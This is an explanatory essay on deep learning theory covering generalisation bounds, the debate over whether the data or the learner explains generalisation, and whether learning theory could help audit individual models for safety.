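Bounds that also depend on the data remained possible. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) considered only the classifiers that gradient descent finds. In its examples, these all had test error below a small number ε, but uniform convergence still gave a bound of more than 1 − ε on the gap between training and test error.

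In rough outline, suppose that every training set A has an equally likely mirror image B, and that a classifier trained on B gets nearly all new inputs right but every example in A wrong. The bound must hold on A for every classifier that training could have produced, including the one trained on B. That classifier's error is 1 on A and at most ε on new inputs, so the bound must allow a gap of at least 1 − ε between the two.

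*Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* raises the more basic objection that no experiment can refute a generalisation bound, because a bound is a theorem and a proof settles whether it is true. Researchers can still test whether networks with lower bounds generalise better. Jiang and colleagues did this and found that many of the complexity measures used in bounds tended to be higher in networks with smaller gaps between training and test performance, the reverse of the expected relationship.

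Theorists have some answers. Two later papers avoid Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample by using an auxiliary set of functions. A tight bound would also be valuable because an engineer could rely on it without running an experiment. The failure of worst-case bounds does not count against theories of average error. The kernel formula for test error includes the target's size in each mode, so it gives different test errors for true and random labels.

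A theorist who read LawrenceC's essay argued against dismissing theory for not yet explaining large models. The theorist said that physicists in the 1930s could not have explained the Sun from black bodies, hydrogen atoms and a few limiting cases, but that those tools eventually led to an explanation. LawrenceC replied that by then physicists already knew what the Sun was made of and had good reason to think that it shone by turning hydrogen into helium. Deep learning researchers have scaling laws, which resemble the known relation between a star's mass and its brightness, but they have only a rudimentary idea of the mechanism by which training produces capable systems. This reply answers the analogy well but leaves open whether theorists should expect to know the mechanism so soon. LawrenceC favours investing more in theory.

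### The learning process or the data

The experiment with random labels also shows that no theory of generalisation can leave out the data. A commenter on LawrenceC's review goes further and argues that learning theory is now quite sophisticated, and that its trouble with the largest language models suggests the missing complexity lies in the data. For example, writing Ruby code is clearly more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive this from the loss functions of the three tasks.

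The commenter cites the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learner does better than others on average over all possible tasks. Success on real tasks must therefore depend on structure that those tasks share. LawrenceC answers that the same theorems imply the learner matters just as much, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data. LawrenceC also asks why a theory of data would be more useful than the existing theory of learning.

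Simon and colleagues say that both are necessary, and evidence from image models supports this. The faces in Levine and Weiss's experiment depended on the network's design as well as the data, and Karkada and colleagues needed the covariance of the images to predict a learning curve.

The theory of data is the less developed of the two. The closest example *thoughts on learning mechanics* gives is a model whose output depends on a single direction of the input. The same piece describes scaling exponents as an especially good test, because one number reflects the data, the design and the training method together. The disagreement between Cagnetta and colleagues and Liu and Gore over whether the exponent depends on the text is therefore a small version of the whole dispute.

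### Averages and the safety of one model

Simon and colleagues cite safety as one reason to build a theory. They argue that governments will struggle to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They also argue that theory could make the study of circuits more rigorous. Researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's representation, or that a circuit occupies only a few components. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold.

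Kunin says in the Imbue interview that engineers choose a bridge's parts directly, but choose only the conditions under which a neural network develops. Knowing how those conditions affect the trained network would help them prevent faults.

LawrenceC objects that learning mechanics does not aim to uncover the algorithm inside a particular network, so an auditor cannot use it to check that network. In the comments on the retraction, LawrenceC and a reader agree that muP has little to do with safety.

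The bracket experiment by Li and colleagues shows how serious this limitation is. Even if a theory exactly predicted their networks' accuracy on familiar strings, an auditor could not tell from it which rule a given network had learned. The theory might help earlier, if engineers could use it to choose data and settings that make the unwanted rule rare, much as Wang and Murfet did on the same task by changing the training data.
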